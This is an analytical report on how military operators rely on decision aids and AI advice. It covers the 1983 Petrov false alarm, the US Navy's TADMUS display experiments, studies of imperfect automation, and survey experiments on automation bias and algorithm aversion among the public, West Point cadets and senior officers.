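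Automation can also flag conflicts between sources. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a test system for tracking drones, compares radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast and displays a warning when the two disagree. The warning does not show which source is wrong. A military aircraft may have good reason not to broadcast its position, so a crew that treated every mismatch as a sign of hostility would repeat the mistake of reading too much into a missing IFF reply.

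No calculation can recover information that none of the sources contain. If a ship never received an airliner's flight plan, ten radars could fix the aircraft's position precisely and still leave its identity in doubt.

Fusion also cannot establish how reliable a source is in conditions that nobody has measured. The 95% and 5% in the Bayes example have to come from tests or past use. With these rates, a contact that the sensor does not flag has about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. If an enemy found a way to avoid the sensor, so that it flagged only 20% of hostile contacts, the true chance would rise to about 1.7%, but the aid would still show 0.1%.

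An enemy can also choose when to deceive. It might let a source build up an excellent record for months, then feed it false data on the night of an attack. More past data would not reveal the danger, because it all predates the deception. Researchers have shown in simulation that false data can move a track's identity to another object in a way that is hard to detect. Software can look for known tricks, and a commander can trust a source less when an enemy has a strong motive to corrupt it, but the source's record alone cannot show how much less.

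### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and each target had to pass 28 or 29 checks. His instructions were to base the decision on the computer's readouts, but he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

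Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause. The sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana were in line, and high clouds there may have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. As more clouds reflected the light, the system reported more launches.

If the five reported launches came from one satellite looking at sunlit clouds, they did not corroborate each other. If the checks relied on the same satellite's data, they might have caught a processing fault, but they probably could not have corrected this error either, because the light was real.

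Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He told AP that ground radar could not confirm a launch and that he considered the radar more reliable than the satellites (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). He told the BBC that he was suspicious because the alert was so strong and had passed every check. In another interview, quoted in Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, he said of nuclear war that people "don't start it with only five missiles".

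The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues write that the radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. So the radars would also have detected nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. The small number of missiles reported was better evidence, if Petrov was right to expect any American attack to be massive. Forden suggests that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake.

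Petrov made the right decision, but he told the BBC and AP that he had put the odds at 50-50. He also thought that any of his colleagues would have passed on the alarm, because they were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education. If he was right, his good judgment was an exception among officers in that post. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told AP that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. If so, the safeguard was a rule requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor, and software could apply that rule too.

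Officers cancelled two American false alarms by checking other evidence. In 1979 a training tape caused a warning computer to display a massive Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip generated random missile counts. Both times, according to Forden, officers reviewed the raw sensor data and found no launches. The Soviet Union also seems to have improved its evidence after 1983 by adding a satellite with a different view of the missile fields, so that sunlight could not distort both views at once.

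Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that operators might not question a false warning from a system they consider highly reliable, and that an upgrade can increase their confidence more than it improves the system. He makes this argument about nuclear forces and does not test it, but it fits Petrov's case, since the satellite system was new and Petrov already trusted it less than the radar.

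Well-known false alarms are also a biased sample for judging human performance. Forden describes four (two American, one Soviet and one Russian), none of which led to a nuclear launch. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right all four times, but would also have dismissed a real attack.

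## Laboratory experiments with decision aids

Researchers can avoid the bias of relying on famous false alarms by giving crews the same contacts with and without an aid and measuring the difference. After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy did this in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. The programme's software dates from the 1990s, so the results do not show how well current aids perform. Its records of how officers make mistakes remain more relevant, because people's memory and attention have not changed since then.

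### How officers erred without an aid

The researchers first measured how officers performed with their existing displays. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an experiment with six pairs of officers, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, in a simulated Aegis CIC where other Navy personnel played the supporting crew. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest in each and many more in the background.

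The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The average across the teams and scenarios was 14 such errors, with a range of 9 to 22. The officers took only about half the actions that the rules of engagement required.

Most of the errors were omissions. In one case, officers did nothing when two contacts came within the range at which the rules required action. Officers also reported that an aircraft had turned away when it was still approaching, or forgot whether they had already warned it. Hutchins and colleagues blame limited attention and working memory, since each contact came with up to a dozen pieces of changing data.

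Mistaken firing was rare, with two cases making up 3% of the errors that the researchers attributed to lost situation awareness. In both, the officers had skipped steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft, and the researchers did not necessarily think that firing was wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what overloaded officers fail to do, but it provides little evidence of how often they would shoot down an airliner.

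Some of the officers' mistakes in these baseline tests resembled those made on the Vincennes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first threat assessment for the whole scenario regardless of new information. These were experienced officers working in a laboratory, so such mistakes can occur without the danger of combat.

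### A display of evidence for and against

The TADMUS designers wanted a display that suited the way officers already think. An earlier study of Aegis crews had found that in 87% of exchanges about what was happening, officers matched current events to something familiar. In another 12%, they constructed a story to explain events that did not fit. The prototype had separate panels for these two kinds of reasoning.

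One panel supported quick matching by plotting a track's height and range over time, along with the ranges at which the track and the ship could each fire on the other. An officer could see at a glance whether an aircraft had been climbing, without remembering earlier readings. The large screens on Vincennes had not shown this information.

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a panel called "basis for assessment" that supported the slower reasoning. For each hypothesis, such as "threat" or "non-threat", the panel listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. To accept that an aircraft was a threat, for example, the officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon. Seeing that assumption listed could prompt a commander to send a friendly aircraft to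 take a look.

The designers expected this layout to counter the habit of explaining away conflicting data. Even after an officer had settled on "threat", the screen would still show the contrary evidence and which data were missing. Liebhaber and Feher later proposed a similar layout.

Most of the panels were what Hutchins and colleagues call status displays, which show what is known about a situation. A command display, by contrast, tells the user what to do without giving the reasons. Officers who had tried earlier versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage, so the designers kept it available for every contact.

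One panel, the "response manager", combined the two approaches. It listed the actions the ship's orders required against a particular track. A bar for each action ran from the earliest to the latest useful moment, and a pointer showed how far the aircraft had come. An officer could see both the suggested action and the reason for its timing. The designers intended the panel to reduce the omissions they had recorded in the baseline tests.

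### Tests with eight command teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight teams of expert Navy officers. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with a great many contacts in a short time, some of them highly ambiguous.

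| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late in a scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings to aircraft, and pointing fire-control radar at them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
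| Share of conversation about critical contacts | Slightly higher, but not significantly |

Earlier recognition of critical contacts is probably the most valuable result, because it gave teams more time and options. The two conditions may have converged later because by then the dangerous tracks were obvious on any display. The researchers judged the answers against those of five independent experts, so the result measures agreement with experts, as does the correlation that Liebhaber and Feher reported for their algorithm.

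The increase in defensive actions is harder to interpret, because a crew that defends itself more readily may also fire on more harmless aircraft. Morrison and colleagues did not report how many harmless aircraft the teams engaged with and without the prototype. The officers rated the basis-for-assessment panel highly as a way of avoiding such engagements, but this is only their opinion. The teams did not issue more warnings or use their fire-control radar more often with the prototype, which is some evidence that it had not simply made them more aggressive.

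The scoring method also makes the earlier result less certain, though it does not overturn it. The researchers measured defensive actions with a modified version of an index on which experts record whether a team took each required action in time. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote that getting raters to agree on this index had been a major challenge, and that they had redesigned it and retrained the raters.

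The effect on communication was smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show no difference in the overall rate of clarification. Fewer of the clarifications concerned speed, altitude, radar emissions or the identity of tracks. The routine exchange of sensor data did fall, because officers could read the data themselves.

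Less talking is not always an improvement. On Vincennes, spoken reports spread the false claim that the aircraft was descending, and a display might have stopped that. But on Gettysburg, a spoken warning was one of the last chances to stop the second missile. Encouragingly, officers using the prototype in the TADMUS test tended to ask more often which track an ambiguous order referred to, although the difference was not significant.

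The experiment could not show which panel produced the benefit, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately. The prototype also gave the teams an extra screen of well-organised data, which might have helped even without the lists of evidence. The officers mostly looked at the upper panels, which showed a single track's data, its history and the actions due. They disliked a panel that compared each track with typical threats, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

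For a final TADMUS experiment, Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams on an ordinary simulator with eight that had both the display and several hours of training in decision-making and teamwork. A difference between the groups could show that the combination worked, but not how much of the benefit came from the display. Five other teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure.

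Johnston and colleagues' plan also describes a dilemma that no display can remove. The rules of engagement required a crew to check that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, a hostile aircraft could often fire on the ship before leaving that airspace, so waiting exposed the ship, but warning the aircraft early broke the rules. In the baseline tests, wrongly issued warnings made up 29% of the errors from lost situation awareness. Johnston and colleagues wanted crews to replay such moments on the display after an exercise and plan what they would do next time.

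Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) repeated the main findings in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* and added that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users.

### Wrong recommendations and wrong information

The TADMUS designers chose to show evidence and leave most of the decision to the officers. Other researchers have tested this choice by deliberately introducing errors into an aid. In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a simulated sensor-to-shooter task, in which participants decided which friendly unit should fire on which enemy target. One aid only organised information about the possible pairings, while others ranked the pairings or recommended one. The researchers set the aids at two levels of reliability, so participants received both correct and incorrect advice.

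Correct advice made decisions faster. At the higher of the two levels of overall reliability, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At the lower level, both reduced accuracy.

One reason for the difference is the amount of work left to the participant. Someone with a table of distances still has to compare the pairings, and may notice that one distance looks odd. A recommendation removes the need for that comparison, but the participant can check it only by doing the whole task independently, which takes the time the aid was supposed to save.

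Hutchins and colleagues cite a similar explanation from Andre and Wickens, whose experiments compared status and command displays. With a command display, which recommends a response, users had to work backwards to the situation that would justify it. Users with a status display understood the situation more accurately. A naval officer told to engage a track would similarly want to review the reasons before giving the order.

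Errors in information can also have more limited effects than errors in recommendations. If an aid gives the wrong altitude for an aircraft, the operator still has its course, its emissions and its IFF reply. A recommendation to fire combines all of these, so when it is wrong the operator cannot see which of them was at fault. But this advantage disappears if the operator relies on one piece of information, as the Vincennes crew came to rely on a false Mode II reply.

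People have good reason to check a mostly reliable decision aid less often, so its rare errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Improving an aid from 80% to 95% accuracy would still reduce total errors in most cases, but the remaining errors might be harder for the operator to catch.

### More automation and the cost of failure

Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 professional pilots perform tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks in a flight simulator. Targeting meant identifying a target, selecting a weapon and releasing it. The pilots did this by hand, with partial automation or with full automation, but always did the other two tasks manually. Their tracking was least accurate when they did all the targeting by hand. An aid that works can therefore reduce errors in tasks it does not perform, by giving operators more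 time for them.

The same aid can also cause errors. *Automation*, a study of automated decision aids, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. People with the aid did modestly better when it made no error, but it also led them to miss events that it failed to point out. The researchers attributed these omissions to having an aid rather than to general complacency, since people without one faced the same events.

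Air traffic controllers showed a similar pattern. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave them an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. With a reliable aid, controllers found conflicts sooner and more often than they did by hand. With an imperfect one, their performance on this main task got significantly worse. An aid that missed conflicts tended to do more harm than one that raised false alarms, but the trend was marginal. If it is real, it makes sense, because a controller can check a false alarm but gets no prompt to look for a missed conflict.

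In a 2014 meta-analysis of many such experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but operators had poorer situation awareness and performance suffered more when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as gathering and analysing information. This supports the TADMUS designers' decision to concentrate on information, although most of the evidence comes from systems much older and simpler than current AI.

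Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators using an aid that only displays information make errors on 4% of tracks when it works and 20% when it fails. With an aid that recommends actions, the rates are 2% and 50%. If both aids fail equally often, the second leads to fewer errors overall as long as it fails on less than 6.25% of tracks. A navy could measure the real rates in a simulator, but an enemy might later change the failure rate.

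Some researchers have varied the amount of automation during a task instead of fixing it in advance. The software might take over more work when many contacts arrive and return it to the operator later. Cummings and colleagues cite experiments in which such adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness and lowered workload. But someone has to decide what triggers the change. A rule based on expected events may not suit an unexpected one, and heart rate and similar signals are noisy and vary greatly from person to person. The technology for using such signals was not ready for operations when Cummings and colleagues wrote in the 2000s.

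The failure results also imply a weakness in adaptive automation, which gives the software the most control when the operator is busiest and least able to notice the software's errors.

### What happens when there is less time

Experiments that vary decision time distinguish the time people have to look at a case before an aid gives its advice from the time they have to consider that advice afterwards. In an emergency, the two tend to merge. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) summarise studies of both in *From 911 to Hospital*. People relied more on the AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe beforehand. With enough time after the advice, they evaluated the suggestions better and followed fewer of them blindly.

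So less time does tend to increase reliance on the aid. An air defence operator who has watched a track before the aid labels it can compare the label with their own view. An aid could delay its label to allow this, but an aircraft at 480 knots covers four nautical miles in a 30-second delay, which may be acceptable when it is 80 miles away but not when it is 15 miles away.

Relying more on an aid does not necessarily lower accuracy. The next table uses invented numbers to show why. With ample time, an operator corrects 60% of the aid's wrong labels but overrules 5% of the right ones. With little time, the operator corrects only 20% of the wrong labels and overrules 2% of the right ones. There are only two possible labels, so overruling a wrong one always gives the right answer.

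| Labels the aid gets right, per 100 | Errors with ample time | Errors with little time | Errors if the operator always follows the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 90 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 70 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 30 |

With an aid that gets 70 labels right, time pressure adds about ten errors. With one that gets 98 right, time pressure removes about two errors, because the operator has less opportunity to interfere. Operators would probably check an unreliable aid more closely than a reliable one if they knew which they had. A crew whose aid has suddenly become unreliable does not know this, so it has no reason to slow down even though it is in the worst position in the table.

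A finding that people relied more on a decision aid is incomplete, because they may have followed wrong advice more often, rejected correct advice less often, or both. Researchers need to report the rates of these two errors separately.

Recent work has begun to study military users of newer aids. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) considers how the accuracy of recommendations affects the trust of fighter pilots who control uncrewed aircraft on complex missions. This matters because one pilot may have to direct several aircraft while flying. But pilots' trust can change without a change in their accuracy, since they may say they distrust an aid and still follow it when there is no time to do anything else.

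For their own research on current AI, Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical workers in the United States. The workers worried about AI's technical reliability, its sensitivity to context and its effect on their autonomy. Designers can use such interviews to decide what to test, but interviews cannot show how these workers would use an AI adviser during a cardiac arrest.

### When the combination does better than either alone

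In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments from many fields, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This average result does not support the common claim that keeping a person in charge of an aid combines the strengths of both.

Which comparison is relevant to a navy depends on the decision being made. If a person must approve every engagement, the relevant comparison is between that person with and without the aid, and people performed better with it. A commander deciding whether to let software act alone, as with missile defence in automatic mode, needs to compare the person and software together with whichever of them performs better alone. In that case, adding a person may not improve accuracy.

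Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform the better of the two when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Combinations also did better in tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, than in tasks that involved deciding between options. Identifying a track is a decision between options, while drafting a plan is more like creating content.

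The arithmetic behind the previous table helps to explain the first pattern. Let e be the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, c the share of those errors that the operator corrects, and w the share of right answers that the operator wrongly overrules. The operator and the aid together make fewer errors than the aid alone only if:

c/w > (1 − e)/e

When the aid is wrong in 30% of cases, the operator has to be at least 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong label as a right one to avoid adding errors overall. The required ratio rises to 9 when the aid is wrong in 10% of cases and to 49 when it is wrong in 2%. Few people can tell good advice from bad well enough to reach 49. Someone who is better than the AI at the task is probably better at recognising its mistakes, which may be why those combinations succeeded.

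A human check can still be useful when the aid is very accurate. The formula counts every error equally, but a commander may accept several extra errors on routine tracks to prevent one attack on an airliner. The formula also treats the operator's evidence as fixed, although a separate source such as a flight plan could raise c greatly.

How people and automation divide the work also matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people controlled a changing situation with different amounts of automated help. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the system took over selecting options, operators had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, but performed only slightly better.

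That increase in situation awareness is contrary to the general pattern in Onnasch's meta-analysis, possibly because the operators used the effort they saved to follow the situation, as Hancock's pilots apparently used theirs for tracking. Another crew might use that effort for a different task or stop paying attention.

### Fear, rare failures and years of practice

These experiments can show that a decision aid caused an improvement because, unlike accident investigations, they can test the same people with and without it. The same officers did better with the TADMUS prototype than without it, and the order of the two conditions was balanced, so differences between good and bad crews cannot explain the result.

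Laboratory experiments are more limited in what they can measure about a crew's understanding. Morrison and colleagues inferred situation awareness from actions and questions, but a crew may take the right action for the wrong reason. Some researchers instead stop the simulation and ask participants what is happening. Cummings and colleagues note that this may disrupt the task, and that people who expect questions may behave differently. They also consider participants' ratings of their own awareness of limited use.

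Laboratory experiments can put people under stress, but they can't recreate the fear of being killed. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. If air defence crews react in the same way, they may use an aid less in combat than calm officers did in the laboratory, unless using it has become part of the drill. But the aid could help more in combat if it prompts steps that frightened people would forget.

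Participants also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which might make them quicker to fire or more willing to overrule an aid to see what happens. They expect something to happen within half an hour of starting an air defence scenario, whereas officers on duty may watch ordinary flights for weeks before one requires a decision.

The eight TADMUS teams completed 16 runs with the prototype, which is too few to measure rare errors. Even if no team had fired on a harmless aircraft, the true rate could have been as high as 17% of runs, at the 95% confidence level and treating the runs as independent. Researchers can make failures more common, but participants then learn to expect them. An aid's first failure matters most, but it can surprise each person only once, so eight teams provide at most eight observations of it.

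Years of practice could change the results in either direction. The TADMUS teams had two practice scenarios with the prototype, and Morrison and colleagues considered it a good sign that officers used it effectively after so little experience. After a year at sea, the officers might have learned where its assessments tended to be wrong, but they might also have stopped opening the list of contrary evidence, as Patriot crews stopped questioning their system. To find out, a navy would have to retest the same crews after months of ordinary use and include a few contacts that the aid assesses incorrectly.

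## Survey experiments on when people follow AI advice

A study of eight command teams can't show much about rare errors, but a survey can put thousands of people through the same kind of decision in a few minutes each. Respondents usually judge a case, receive advice labeled as coming from a person or an AI, and may then change their answer. Researchers assign the labels at random, so if people change their answers more often under one label, the label is the likely cause.

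### What a changed answer measures

Researchers measure reliance by the switching rate, which is the share of answers that respondents change. With only two possible answers, the advice either agrees with the respondent's answer or contradicts it.

| First answer | Advice | If the respondent keeps the first answer | If the respondent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Sensible rejection | Possible automation bias |
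| Wrong | Right | Possible algorithm aversion | Sensible use |
| Right | Right | Agreement, so no test of reliance | Probably a slip |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agreement, so no test of reliance | Probably a slip |

The overall rate at which respondents switch their answers to match the AI's advice includes both sensible use and automation bias. Even following wrong advice is automation bias only if the respondent could see evidence against it, since someone who cannot see the aircraft properly may be right to defer.

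### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used this design with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents used features of an aircraft's shape to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to give their first answer.

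The advice came from either "a human analyst" or "an AI algorithm". Respondents read that this adviser had either been extensively tested and trained for the task or was still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, respondents received no advice and could not switch.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. About half of the advice was wrong, so about half of it would have contradicted the first answer. If respondents switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in roughly 46% of those rounds.

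Respondents switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points for either kind of adviser. Respondents' own ability made more difference. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

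The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing. A typical respondent therefore had little reason to prefer their own answer to a tested adviser's, and much of the switching may have been sensible given what they had been told. But however the adviser was described, its advice was no better than chance over the whole experiment, so ignoring all of it would not have lowered a respondent's accuracy on average.

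### Reliance and knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people know more about it. They scored each respondent's background from 0 to 1 by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Using a statistical model, they estimated a switching rate of 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

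The fall at high scores is less certain than the rise before it. The published coefficients give 16% for a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19%, close to the rate for people with the least background. Few respondents scored near that level, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The model also uses a squared term, which can only produce a single smooth bend, and a few unusual respondents at one end can strongly affect the curve's shape.

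Horowitz and Kahn's appendix gives more direct evidence about judgement than the switching rate, since a lower rate would not by itself show better judgement. Among respondents with low practice scores, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. One would expect about 50% from people who follow advice without telling good from bad, so the more knowledgeable respondents seem to have been more selective.

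### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for military personnel on this task, because there was no reason to expect the two to differ. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

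The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful respondent could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
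| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public. The estimates are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and respondents' background in AI and attitudes to it, and their margins of error do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public). The exact switching rates are less certain, because the paper's descriptive statistics put them at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in the table. Cadets still switched much less by either measure.

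Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, partly because they responded to how well tested the adviser was and hardly at all to whether it was human. Responding to a description of testing is sensible, but in this experiment advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others, so relying on the description could not make anyone more accurate. The result shows that cadets take claims about testing seriously, which would help if the supplier was honest but hurt if it was careless.

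### What the aversion figure includes

The last row of the table seems to overstate algorithm aversion, which appears there to be far more common than automation bias in both groups. The 516 cadet rounds and 1,592 public rounds match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so the figures imply that participants kept their first answer in roughly 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Many must have done so because their answer was already right.

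A better measure would count only rounds in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets would have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the public about four-fifths. These estimates are rough because time pressure and hidden features could have changed accuracy, but they show that the cadets may have been less averse as well as less biased. The study therefore can't support its conclusion that the two groups were equally averse.

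The same problem makes the finding on automation bias stronger. A person can switch from a right answer to a wrong one only if their first answer was right, and cadets' first answers were probably right more often, which gave them more opportunities to be misled. They still followed wrong advice less often.

Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, claiming that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry does not support this account, because it found that the crew misread the ship's data rather than overruling an "airliner" label.

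### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation. Cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for cadet status. The researchers tested for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the larger survey.

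Many other explanations are possible. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample. Volunteers from a selective academy may also have paid more attention, which would explain their better practice scores. Five practice rounds are too few to adjust fully for skill.

The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely known. The researchers argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but the experiment depends on what people think when they read that "an AI algorithm" disagrees with them. Wood and colleagues point out that people now use "AI" for virtually any system that automates a complex task. The public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025 may therefore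 have had quite different systems in mind.

To find out whether training reduces automation bias, the academy could randomly assign cadets to take an AI course before or after the test.

### Senior officers' stated trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed people with much more experience than cadets. They were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war against an equal opponent in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology. He randomly varied nine features of the technology so that he could estimate the effect of each one separately, a method called a conjoint experiment. Officers rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

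Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, and the highest number lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person, while international regulation raised it by about the same amount. Adversaries' use of the technology had no clear effect.

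In *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko summarised service members as questioning the merits of working with machines in such a war, but the officers' average trust was above the midpoint of the scale for almost every feature he tested. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That attitude could lead to algorithm aversion if the officer applied it literally during an attack, but the survey cannot show whether the officer would.

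The survey also differed greatly from a decision under pressure. The scenarios told officers how precise the system was and how many civilians had died, whereas a watch officer has to decide before knowing the outcome. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce stresses such as anxiety and lack of sleep. His results are more useful for predicting which systems senior officers will agree to adopt than for predicting how a crew will treat a label on a track.

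### Israeli personnel and strike approval

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments that tested a replica of an AI targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less aversion when the aid explained its recommendations. The abstract is reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

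*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) appears to describe the same research. Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

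These results weaken the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they measure approval rather than accuracy. Officers who hesitate over a strike that would kill many civilians may be showing good judgement. Their hesitation is aversion to AI only if the AI's information was at least as reliable as their own. Explanations that increase approval could also increase approval of bad targets, so a test of their value must include recommendations known to be wrong.

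The findings also contrast with a Lavender user's account of spending 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. But the survey findings and the user's account could both be accurate, since a survey participant has no backlog and no commander waiting for more targets.

### Testing a live watch team

All respondents in the aircraft survey answered before they saw any advice. On a warship, the aid's label may appear with the track, before anyone has formed an opinion. Hou and colleagues' summary of other experiments suggests that people rely more on AI when they have had little time to look for themselves first, so the surveys may underestimate automation bias at sea. The cadets' survey also took a median of only 12 minutes, too short for anyone to get used to an aid that is nearly always right.

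A navy could test this with experienced crews in a simulator, using an aid that is right about 95% of the time and whose wrong labels sometimes conflict with evidence on another console. Researchers could show some crews a harmless aircraft labelled "hostile" and other crews the same aircraft with no label, then compare how often each group prepared to fire. This comparison would not require asking crews for a first answer. The test would also need attackers wrongly labelled "friendly", because the published analyses do not separate errors that lead to false engagements from those that lead to missed threats.

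If crews acted on few wrong labels, accepted most correct ones, and kept doing so as more tracks arrived, that would support the West Point result. If wrong labels misled busy crews about as often as they misled the public, the cadets' advantage would seem to depend on quiet conditions. If crews often rejected correct "hostile" labels, that would instead support the Israeli finding of aversion.

Such a test would need about 180 wrong labels in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 8% and 18%. If each crew saw only six, so that crews did not start expecting them, the test would need 30 crews per condition, and more if members of the same crew tend to repeat an error.

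Researchers should also record what each crew member believed before the team acted, because a ship may fire on a wrong label even when one operator has recognised the mistake. On Gettysburg, people who had doubts did not manage to stop the second missile. Kahn and colleagues recommend team experiments for a related reason, since personnel may be under standing orders to trust an aid more than its accuracy justifies.

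The simulator could also include an attacker that the aid never flags, to test whether people miss it because they rely on the aid. The aircraft surveys could not measure this kind of automation bias, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their first answer.

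## US Air Force trials of AI planning tools, 2025 and 2026

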